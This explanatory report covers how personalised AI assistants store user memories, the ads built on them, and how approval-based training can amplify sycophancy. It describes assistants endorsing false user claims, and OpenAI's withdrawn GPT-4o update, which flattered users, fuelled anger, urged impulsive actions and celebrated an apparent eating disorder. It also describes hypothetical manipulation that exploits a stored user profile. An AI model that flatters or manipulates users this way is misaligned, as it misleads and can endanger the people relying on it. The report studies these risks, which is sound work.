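# Risks to users from personalised AI assistants: sycophancy, manipulation and privacy

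## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be personalised?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic). Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. A personalised assistant adapts its answers to what a user has told it, what it has stored about that user, or what it has inferred, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Companies say this makes assistants more useful. Critics worry that an assistant that holds information about its user will flatter that user, gain undue influence over them, or reveal private information.

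### One model, many contexts

The model is the same for everyone. Its developer trains it, and the numbers that make up the finished model do not change when somebody chats with it. The context does change. It consists of all the text the model receives before it answers: the developer's general instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation and the new question. The model can follow a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, Sampson and Bogen (2025) compare this short-term record to sticky notes, which are quick to use and easily overloaded. If a user mentions living in Chicago's Wicker Park, the assistant suggests restaurants near there, but that detail is lost in a new session unless the software has another way to carry it over.

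Most personalisation is such a device. It keeps information about the user outside the model (this is what "memory" means here) and adds some of it to the context later. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, put the idea in a formula:

$$y = f(q \oplus \phi(C_u))$$

Here $q$ is the question, $C_u$ is everything the system holds on user $u$, $\phi$ selects or condenses part of it, $\oplus$ joins the result to the question, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the answer. The model is the same for every user, so all personalisation comes from $\phi(C_u)$. Products differ mainly in what they include there and who decides what to include.

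### The main methods

Custom instructions are the simplest form of personalisation. The user writes a few lines in the settings ("I teach chemistry; keep answers short"), and the software adds them to later conversations. Because the user wrote the lines, they know exactly what the software is adding.

Saved memories are notes that the model writes during a conversation and the software stores for later use. When OpenAI introduced them in 2024, the programmer Simon Willison found the mechanism described in ChatGPT's general instructions. The model had a tool named "bio", and whatever it wrote there would appear in its context in future conversations (Willison, 2024, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). Dash et al. (2026) distinguish between notes that a user explicitly requests and notes that the system chooses to save by itself.

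Notes cover only what someone thought to write down, so companies also draw on past chats directly. Claude searches old conversations for relevant passages and adds them to the current context. Willison found that these searches appear on screen as they happen, so the user can tell when older material has been added. ChatGPT used a different method in 2025. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got it to print its own context, and his Embrace The Red blog post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes a ready-made summary of older chats together with the user's own messages from about forty recent ones. ChatGPT could not recall one-off conversations from a year or so earlier, which suggests that it was not searching at all. The evidence is a model's printout of its own instructions, and Rehberger found that it had misplaced some lines, but a second account largely matched it. OpenAI has since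 rebuilt the system.

Each design has its own weaknesses. A digest is short and takes little computation but loses detail, as Liu and colleagues note, while a search keeps the detail but may fetch the wrong records. The assistant also receives the digest whether or not it is relevant to the question. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes asking for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. Willison had mentioned the town in other chats.

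A user profile is a short summary of a user's traits, views and circumstances. Unlike a record of what was said, it can contain conclusions that the user never stated. OpenAI now builds its summaries with a background process that reads many conversations and updates the summary over time. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the June 2026 version, gives the example of a line about a July trip to Singapore, which is rewritten to describe a past trip once July is over. The user can read and correct a summary page, but OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the page may leave things out. Sampson and Bogen point out that some systems instead compress a user's behaviour into a long string of numbers, which makes it hard to tell which characteristics the system has picked up.

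Some assistants can also use data from a person's connected accounts, as well as their chats. Google's Personal Intelligence, launched as a test version in January 2026, lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history if the user switches the connection on. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the booking, looks up past restaurant reservations to gauge the user's taste, and then writes a list. Since one person's emails and photos can far exceed what even a very long context window can hold, the system has to select and condense the relevant pieces, a step Google calls "context packing".

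An assistant can pick the wrong details about a user, or misread them. One of Venkatachary's examples is a trip to Australia planned around coffee shops because the user likes them. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, imagines a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. The model wrongly infers that the parent plays golf, but their son is the one who plays.

The last method changes the model itself. A developer can train a small add-on for each user and leave the large shared model unchanged, or train on one person's preference data, a record of which of several answers that person preferred. Researchers have built both kinds. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the obstacles: most users supply too little data, the model may learn quirks in that data, and training takes much more computing than adding text.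 Sampson and Bogen found that companies mostly used such training to fit a model to an industry or a group of customers, and rarely to an individual. OpenAI may also train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but that changes the model for everybody, so it is not personalisation in the sense used here.

### One remark, followed through

Suppose that a user called Hanne asks an assistant for help with the week's cooking. The model receives something like this:

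```
General instructions, the same for every user.

Message, 2 March: Can you suggest some dinners for this week?
I'm allergic to peanuts, and since the divorce I only cook for one.
```

The model suggests dinners. It also writes a note, which the software files under Hanne's account:

```
1. 2 March. The user is allergic to peanuts.
2. 2 March. The user is divorced and cooks for one.
```

Nothing in the model has changed. Nearly three weeks later Hanne opens a new chat with a new question, and the software assembles a new context:

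```
General instructions, the same for every user.

Notes about this user:
1. 2 March. The user is allergic to peanuts.
2. 2 March. The user is divorced and cooks for one.

Message, 20 March: What could I bring to the office picnic?
```

The assistant suggests a lentil salad and avoids satay. A colleague with no stored notes who asks the same question might well get satay. Hanne typed one line that day, but the model's input was one continuous text containing both her question and the old notes.

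By the summer a background process has gone through four months of her chats, and the context contains a further entry:

```
The user often writes late at night and tends to look for
reassurance before making decisions. Confidence: high.
```

Hanne never wrote that, though it may be true. The layout here simplifies the one Rehberger reconstructed on Embrace The Red in 2025. At that time, saved notes had dates and inferred entries had a confidence label, which was "high" in every entry Rehberger saw. Current products may arrange the text differently.

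### Personality is a different thing

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data policy, distinguishes personalisation from personality, two trends that public debate tends to confuse. In FPF's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, personalisation covers features that adapt to an individual's preferences, behaviour, history or context. Personality covers human-like traits such as a tone of voice, a style and sometimes an invented backstory. An assistant can therefore be warm, chatty or eager to please without holding any facts about the user. Among the company examples that FPF collected, Meta's assistant remembers that a user is vegan and adjusts later recipes, which is personalisation. In its general instructions for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic told the model never to open by calling a question good or fascinating, which is personality because the same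 instruction applied for every user.

Personality and personalisation overlap. A user can ask for a relentlessly upbeat running coach, and a system might adopt an English accent because the user's connection appears to come from London. The distinction still matters for working out what causes an assistant's behaviour. FPF lists excessive flattery among the risks of personality, and adds that intimate knowledge of the user may make it worse. An assistant that flatters Hanne may flatter everyone, so to show that personalisation causes the flattery, an experimenter has to put the same question to the same model with and without her information and compare the answers.

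### Sycophancy, manipulation and misplaced information

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and a model that would otherwise answer 6 agrees with the user. If the user had claimed 6, this would have been ordinary agreement. Many experiments measure sycophantic agreement as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that warrants correction. The paper treats praise separately because a model can praise a user excessively whether the sum is right or wrong.

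Most conversations have no single correct answer to check the assistant's response against. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes "perspective sycophancy", in which the model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint in how it frames information, and acknowledges that what counts as excessive depends on a value judgement. This kind of sycophancy is the hardest to tell apart from good personalisation. An assistant that uses farming examples to explain a tax rule to a farmer is personalising well. But if it summarises a dispute over farm subsidies and leaves out the taxpayers' case because the user's profile lists them as a farmer, it is being sycophantic, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

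Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by any means, including good arguments. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, illustrate the difference with a fitness coach, who may cite the proven health benefits of exercise or may shame the client about their body. They think the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because a real coach may well do both in the same session. In Hanne's case, an assistant that recommends a savings account by comparing interest rates is persuading her without manipulating her, but it would be manipulating her if it drew on the profile entry about reassurance and told her late at night that people who wait always regret it.

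Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that defining it as "bypassing reason" misses some cases, such as charm and peer pressure, and includes innocent ones, since people accept most of what others tell them without conscious deliberation. Many definitions also require the manipulator to intend to manipulate, which is a further difficulty. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid it by defining manipulative outputs through the means they use and their likely effect on a person's decision-making. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep the word "deliberately" but count two separate harms: the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's ability to decide, and any bad result if it succeeds.

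For privacy, the most useful concept is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting in which it was shared, not on whether it stays secret. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that describing a flow means naming the type of information, its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns and the terms on which it passes. For example, a user called Hanne tells an assistant about her divorce to get recipes that serve one. If the assistant later drafts an email to her manager and mentions the divorce as a reason for a missed deadline, the recipient and the terms have both changed, and her privacy has suffered even though she volunteered the fact. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) stresses that this can happen even when the user opted in to the memory feature.

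Some of the theory's gaps affect personalised assistants. According to *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), it covers meaningful facts that someone passes on but not facts that a system infers, which would exclude the entry about Hanne's need for reassurance. It also takes its standards from established norms. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) acknowledges that some flows have no norm yet, and for those the theory may give no answer. If assistants that remember everything become normal, the norms may also shift to permit them.

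### Plainly harmless uses

Much personalisation raises none of these problems. The clearest case is leaving peanuts out of Hanne's recipes, since she supplied the fact for that purpose and forgetting it could hurt her. Remembering that she cooks for one is also harmless as long as the assistant uses it only to set portions. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks which parts to buy for "my setup". Without memory, the assistant gives a long compatibility checklist, but with memory it names the part that fits the camera. Remembering that a user prefers window seats, or how a manager likes updates written, is similar. In all these cases the user could have typed the fact again and would have wanted the same answer, so memory mainly saves typing.

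Even an allergy is health information, however, and companies have to decide how to treat health information as a whole. Claude does not store health topics unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as its example of why someone might turn the setting on.

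## Why do AI companies compete to personalise their assistants?

Companies first promoted personalisation as a way to save users typing. When OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it told users that they would no longer have to repeat information. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have since built their own versions. They have a commercial reason to do so, because an assistant that holds a user's details is more useful to that user, who would lose that benefit by leaving. Companies that sell advertising have another reason, because the same details can help them choose which ads to show.

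### The race since 2024

Most of the dates below come from the companies' announcements, including OpenAI's notes on ChatGPT's memory. The dates for Microsoft, Meta and Gemini's first memory features come from *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies market memory.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | Starts testing saved memories in ChatGPT |
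| September 2024 | OpenAI | Opens saved memories to free and paying users |
| November 2024 | Google | Adds "Saved info" to Gemini |
| February 2025 | Google | Lets Gemini refer to past chats |
| 4 April 2025 | Microsoft | Announces memory for its assistant, Copilot |
| 10 April 2025 | OpenAI | Lets ChatGPT draw on all past conversations, for paying users first |
| 29 April 2025 | Meta | Markets its AI app as "built to get to know you" |
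| June 2025 | OpenAI | Gives free users a lighter version of the April feature |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Extends Claude's memory from business customers to individual subscribers |
| January 2026 | Google | Launches Personal Intelligence for paying US subscribers |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Makes memory free and simplifies importing from rivals |
| March 2026 | Google | Makes Personal Intelligence free in the US and adds imports from rivals |
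| June 2026 | OpenAI | Releases a new version of the process that updates ChatGPT's summary of each user |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Extends memory to Cowork, its assistant for office tasks |

The marketing changed along with the features. In 2024 OpenAI was offering to remember information. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that Copilot remembers "who you are", and six days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to systems that get to know people over their whole lives. Marketing copy shows what companies think customers want, though Gaertner points out that it is no guide to how a system works. Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reached much the same view of what customers want within about four months.

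New features usually go to paying subscribers first and reach free users within months. ChatGPT's use of past conversations took eight weeks to reach free users. Google's Personal Intelligence took about two months to become free for everyone in the US, according to *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026). Claude's memory took a little over four months, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) links the timing to a surge of new users whom Anthropic wanted to keep. By August, memory was on by default for individual accounts and off by default for organisations, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

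Google starts with an advantage because it already stores years of many people's searches, emails and photos, including those of people who have never opened Gemini. Personal Intelligence can use all of this data once they switch the connection on. Woodward calls this "a key differentiator", because users don't have to send sensitive data to another company before personalisation can begin. That is a fair point about privacy, but it also means that a rival has to persuade the same users to connect their accounts or tell it about themselves from scratch.

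### What a user loses by leaving

Economists call what a customer loses by changing supplier a switching cost. For an assistant, much of that cost can be the memory left behind. Suppose that a rival is better than a user's current assistant by an amount $a$, and that the memory left behind is worth $m$. Ignoring other costs, the user gains by moving only if

$$a > m$$

Suppose a rival comes out that Hanne would value at $2 a month more than her present assistant if neither knew anything about her, an advantage of $24 over a year. If she switched, she would have to explain her diet, job and habits again, and put up with worse answers until the rival caught up. If she would pay $40 to avoid that, she stays, although the rival is the better product. Her current assistant could fall up to $40 a year behind before she had a reason to leave.

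The numbers are invented, but the example shows why both companies care about memory. If what the assistant remembers about Hanne becomes worth $80 to her, a rival's assistant has to be more than $80 better for her to switch. Her current company can therefore keep her by improving its assistant or by adding to what it remembers, and adding to its memory may be cheaper.

An import tool changes the sum. If it carries over a share $s$ of the memory's value, Hanne loses only the rest, and she moves if

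$$a > (1 - s)\,m$$

If three-quarters of the $40 carries over, she loses $10 and gains $24, so she moves. She breaks even if 40% carries over. With the $80 memory, the break-even share rises to 70%, so a long-standing user needs a much more complete import than a recent one. Data that the new company already holds also makes switching easier. If Hanne has used Gmail for ten years, Gemini may be able to replace part of her old assistant's memory without importing anything.

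It is hard to say how much the effort of starting again deters people from switching assistants. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* asserts that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memories and chat history. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), Google's announcement of Gemini's import tools, says that starting again can feel "daunting". Neither source measures the effect, and Google had an interest in promoting its tools. The rush to Claude in early March 2026 suggests that the effort is not prohibitive, since Bloomberg dates it to the days before Anthropic made memory free, although some of those people may have kept both assistants.

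### Importing a memory copies it

The usual import tool is a written request supplied by the new company. The user pastes it into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored. The user then pastes the result into the new assistant. Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's request. It asks for the user's name, location, job, family, interests, projects, goals and preferences, word for word where possible and with nothing left out. Google offers the same copy-and-paste route and also accepts a file containing the user's entire chat history. When Google launched these tools, they were not available in the European Economic Area (EEA), the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

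An assistant's summary of what it remembers may be incomplete. *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) reports that when Joshi asked ChatGPT what it knew about Joshi's personal life, its summary only partly matched the saved memories in the settings. A user who relies on such a summary can't easily tell what is missing or how much of the memory's value has transferred.

Pasting a summary into Gemini does not delete the profile from ChatGPT, where the user has to delete saved memories separately from the chats they came from. Both companies then hold the profile, and a person who tries three assistants may leave a copy with each. The summary also passes on the old assistant's conclusions about the user, along with the facts. If Hanne's old assistant writes out the entry about her need for reassurance, the new one receives it as part of her memory, without the late-night conversations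 that would let anyone check it.

How often this happens is unknown. Importing reduces lock-in, which clearly benefits users because they can leave a worse assistant without starting again, but it does so by giving more companies the same personal details.

### Advertising as a second motive

A subscription business needs an assistant that people will pay for. An advertising business also gains from knowing what people are about to buy, and people tell assistants a lot about this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to sell ads as part of an effort to find new revenue before a possible stock market listing. OpenAI says that ads pay for free and cheap access, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account.

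OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles before the company began showing ads. Advertising is to support OpenAI's mission by widening access. Ads do not influence answers, and they are labelled and kept separate from them. Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them user data. Users can turn off personalisation and clear their ad data, and they always have a way to avoid ads. OpenAI does not try to maximise time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust ahead of revenue.

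ChatGPT began showing ads in the US on 9 February 2026, to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads. At first, advertisers had to be in a closed trial and spend at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self serve expands*, but within about three months any US business could buy ads through a website. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by the end of August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. On 21 October, it said in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that the ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then, though not all of them see ads.

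### Which chats and memories select an ad

Ads in ChatGPT normally appear below an answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone researching recipes who sees an ad for meal kits or grocery delivery. OpenAI always uses the current conversation to select ads, and advertisers can supply hints about the topics they want. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system may also use past chats, memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads if the user has personalised ads switched on. When several ads would fit, advertisers' bids also affect which one appears.

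So the memory that helps ChatGPT answer Hanne's questions can also help choose the ads beneath the answers. According to OpenAI, clicking on an ad or hiding it adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. Hanne can use a separate switch to stop past chats and memory from being used for ads. If she turns off ad personalisation altogether, the choice of ads depends only on the current conversation and basic details such as her rough location and language. Temporary chats have no ads. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics, such as health, mental health and politics. Its examples don't include divorce, so Hanne can't tell from them whether it would keep ads away from chats about hers.

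Advertisers can upload their own lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, according to *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the technology news site 404 Media. OpenAI matches the entries to ChatGPT accounts. If a kitchenware shop has Hanne's email address from an old order, it can upload it with its other customers' addresses and show an ad only to people on the list, or to everyone except them. The shop can also bid up to ten times as much to reach people on the list, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*.

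An advertiser can aim ads at a list only if it has at least 25,000 matched users, though a shorter list can still exclude people. Advertisers don't learn which individuals matched, and OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours. 404 Media tried the system by buying two ads, both warning that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats, and asking for them to appear to people discussing privacy. Cox acknowledges that customer lists are fairly standard in online advertising. Using them alongside the prompts that people type is new, and Cox doubts that most users know about it.

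OpenAI also gives advertisers tracking code for their own websites. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) found that the code sends an identifier tied to the visitor's ChatGPT account, along with details of the page, such as the products someone is looking at. Buchodi reproduced the mechanism on one phone and checked it against traffic from 1,029 web addresses. This is good evidence that OpenAI can connect visits to those sites with a ChatGPT account, but not that it uses the browsing data to select ads or passes it to the assistant. OpenAI presents the code mainly as a way to measure whether ads lead to sales.

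More of these connections are coming. Osmundson (2026), in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*, relays a report that LiveRamp, a company that helps businesses match customer records, will let advertisers target ChatGPT ads at their own customers. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* describes a change to OpenAI's privacy policy that allows new ways of sharing data between OpenAI and its advertising partners. EMARKETER calls this a departure from the promise never to sell data, but acknowledges that the new policy does not authorise sales. OpenAI seems to have kept the literal promise, but that promise only ever covered data it sells to advertisers, not data it receives from them through customer lists and tracking code.

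### Europe and Meta

ChatGPT ads began in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026 without personalisation, so they are selected using only the conversation, the user's general location and device type, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences*. While this lasts, OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid customer lists in campaigns aimed at the EEA or Switzerland. Personalised ads may follow. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes a notice, apparently the European one, in which OpenAI says it will ask users to opt in before personalised ads begin. In the US, users have to find the setting and turn personalisation off. European consent rules probably explain much of this difference.

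Meta started using AI chats for advertising before ChatGPT had any ads. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta offered no separate setting to keep AI chats out of ad selection.

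ChatGPT shows ads in the same product where the conversation took place. A remark to Meta's assistant can affect what a person sees days later in a different app, among posts from friends. Meta's use of conversations is harder to defend by the standard of contextual integrity. But OpenAI now collects data from advertisers' websites, as Meta has for years, so the two companies' methods are becoming more alike.

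### Does competition raise the risks?

The argument that competition puts users at risk has three steps. First, competition pushes companies to personalise their assistants more. Second, personalisation makes users less likely to switch and makes advertising more valuable. Third, pursuing these two benefits leads companies to build assistants that flatter users, steer them or expose their information. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

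AI companies compete on their assistants' memory. Google and Anthropic built tools specifically to bring users over from other assistants. Assistants that once kept a few notes now draw on whole chat histories and, with permission, on email and photos. OpenAI confirms that it can use memories to select ads.

Whether rivalry caused the growth is less certain. Woodward describes Personal Intelligence as the answer to a top user request, and Joshi, who wants users to have far more control over memory, accepts that people are likely to find a more personalised assistant more useful. A company with no rivals might have built the same features for that reason, or for advertising revenue. Rivalry could explain why the launches came close together, but so could the technology becoming good enough for every company at about the same time. Rivalry probably had more effect on how quickly free users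 got the features, as with Claude in March 2026.

The claim that advertising will lead to biased answers is an inference. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its developer trained it to bring in advertising revenue. This concern depends on whether the developer does train the model that way. OpenAI says that the ads run on separate systems, that advertisers cannot alter or rank answers, and that ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. If this description is accurate, it rules out the most direct kind of influence. But over several years, a company that earns money from shopping conversations could still come to prefer a model that encourages them. Testing this would require comparing answers to the same shopping questions over time, with and without advertisers in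 the market.

Even without advertising, a company competing for users' approval has some reason to make its assistant flattering, because people tend to rate flattering answers higher. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. That update changed the model for everyone, so it is evidence about the effects of pursuing approval, not of remembering individual users.

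### Competition can also reward restraint

Defenders of competition can cite many of the same facts. Companies built import tools to win each other's customers, but these tools also make it easier for users to leave an assistant that flatters too much or handles data badly. Competition also gives companies a reason to advertise their restraint. Google says that it does not train Gemini directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or photo library. Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory by default. It also keeps a separate memory for each project so that work and private matters don't mix, a feature that Axios highlighted in *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). Anthropic reports in *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) that, before offering memory to individual subscribers, it tested whether the feature would reinforce harmful patterns or make Claude too accommodating.

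Competition has even delayed advertising. In December 2025 OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and paused its work on ads to focus on the quality of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land. The pause was short, with the first ads appearing in February 2026, but it shows that a company under pressure may put improving its product ahead of advertising revenue.

For competition to protect users, they have to notice the differences between assistants. Hanne can tell within an afternoon whether an assistant plans good dinners, but she can't see whether it has drawn a wrong conclusion about her or which lists her email address is on. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. The ads may have been harmless, or users may not have known enough about them to object, in which case a more careful rival would have gained little.

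To avoid ads in ChatGPT, users have to either pay for a more expensive plan or accept fewer free messages and lose tools such as image generation. Those who can't afford the more expensive plan are left to choose between ads and a less useful assistant.

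## Does training on user approval teach assistants to agree?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their ratings learn to agree. If this is right, training on approval will tend to produce a flattering assistant, even if the assistant remembers nothing about its users. Sound mathematics and one famous case support this explanation, but experiments from 2026 suggest that it leaves out a lot.

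### From ratings to a reward

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers that people or other models have written. Preference training comes next. From preference data, in the form of many thousands of choices between two answers, the developer builds a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The most common formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

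$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before.

Suppose Hanne tells her assistant that freezing raw chicken kills any salmonella in it, which is false. The assistant can agree with her or correct her, and before preference training it agrees 20% of the time. Raters comparing the two kinds of answer pick the agreeing one 55% of the time, so the gap between their scores is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2.

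Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what training does with such a gap. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for this kind of training.) If $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training and $p'$ the share afterwards, their result for this simple case is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\beta (r_A - r_B)}$$

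$\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table shows the effect on Hanne's assistant, and what the effect would have been if the raters had favoured correction by the same small margin.

| Training pressure ($\beta$) | Assistant agrees, if 55% of raters' choices favour agreement | Assistant agrees, if 55% favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
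| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

The raters favoured agreement by only 55:45, yet with enough optimisation pressure the assistant endorses the mistake most of the time. This happens because training pushes the assistant towards higher-scoring answers rather than reproducing the raters' split, and agreement scores slightly higher.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed with Hanne 1% of the time would reach only 7% at $\beta = 10$, because this kind of training can only shift weight among answers that the model already gives. Strong preferences also count for more than weak ones, so training can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. If agreement wins by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten but loses by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average gap favours correction.

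These calculations assume unlimited ratings and perfect training. Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score made sycophancy more common. On the other questions, which were the majority, it made sycophancy rarer.

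Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings in training the flattering update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of the update. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on the ratings and ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting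 sycophancy.

Extending the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores correction 0.2 higher than agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 0.3 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, correction comes out 0.1 ahead and training makes the assistant less sycophantic. If the same two rewards are weighted equally, agreement comes out 0.05 ahead and training makes the assistant more sycophantic.

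OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering users, ChatGPT behaved in more worrying ways, according to OpenAI: it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

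By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's general instructions, which was the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well.

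OpenAI said that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presented personalisation as part of the remedy. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. It argued that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week. That may be true of tone, but users who like flattery could also choose a personality that gives them more of it.

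OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

The episode is the best evidence that training on approval has made a widely used product worse. It is weaker evidence of how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and neither account compares the model with and without the reward based on those ratings.

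### What raters actually prefer

If assistants learn flattery from ratings, the ratings should favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looked for this preference in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic compiled, paid workers picked the more helpful of two answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a website that compares models. For Community Alignment, people in five countries each chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

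A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It separately flagged inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim did not deserve it. Each gap below, in percentage points, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement alone.

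| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People tended to prefer agreeable answers, but often because the user was right. When the user made a correct factual claim, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, both above the dataset's average. Preferred answers were also less likely to contradict a user who had made a sound claim, which is a good thing for a model to learn.

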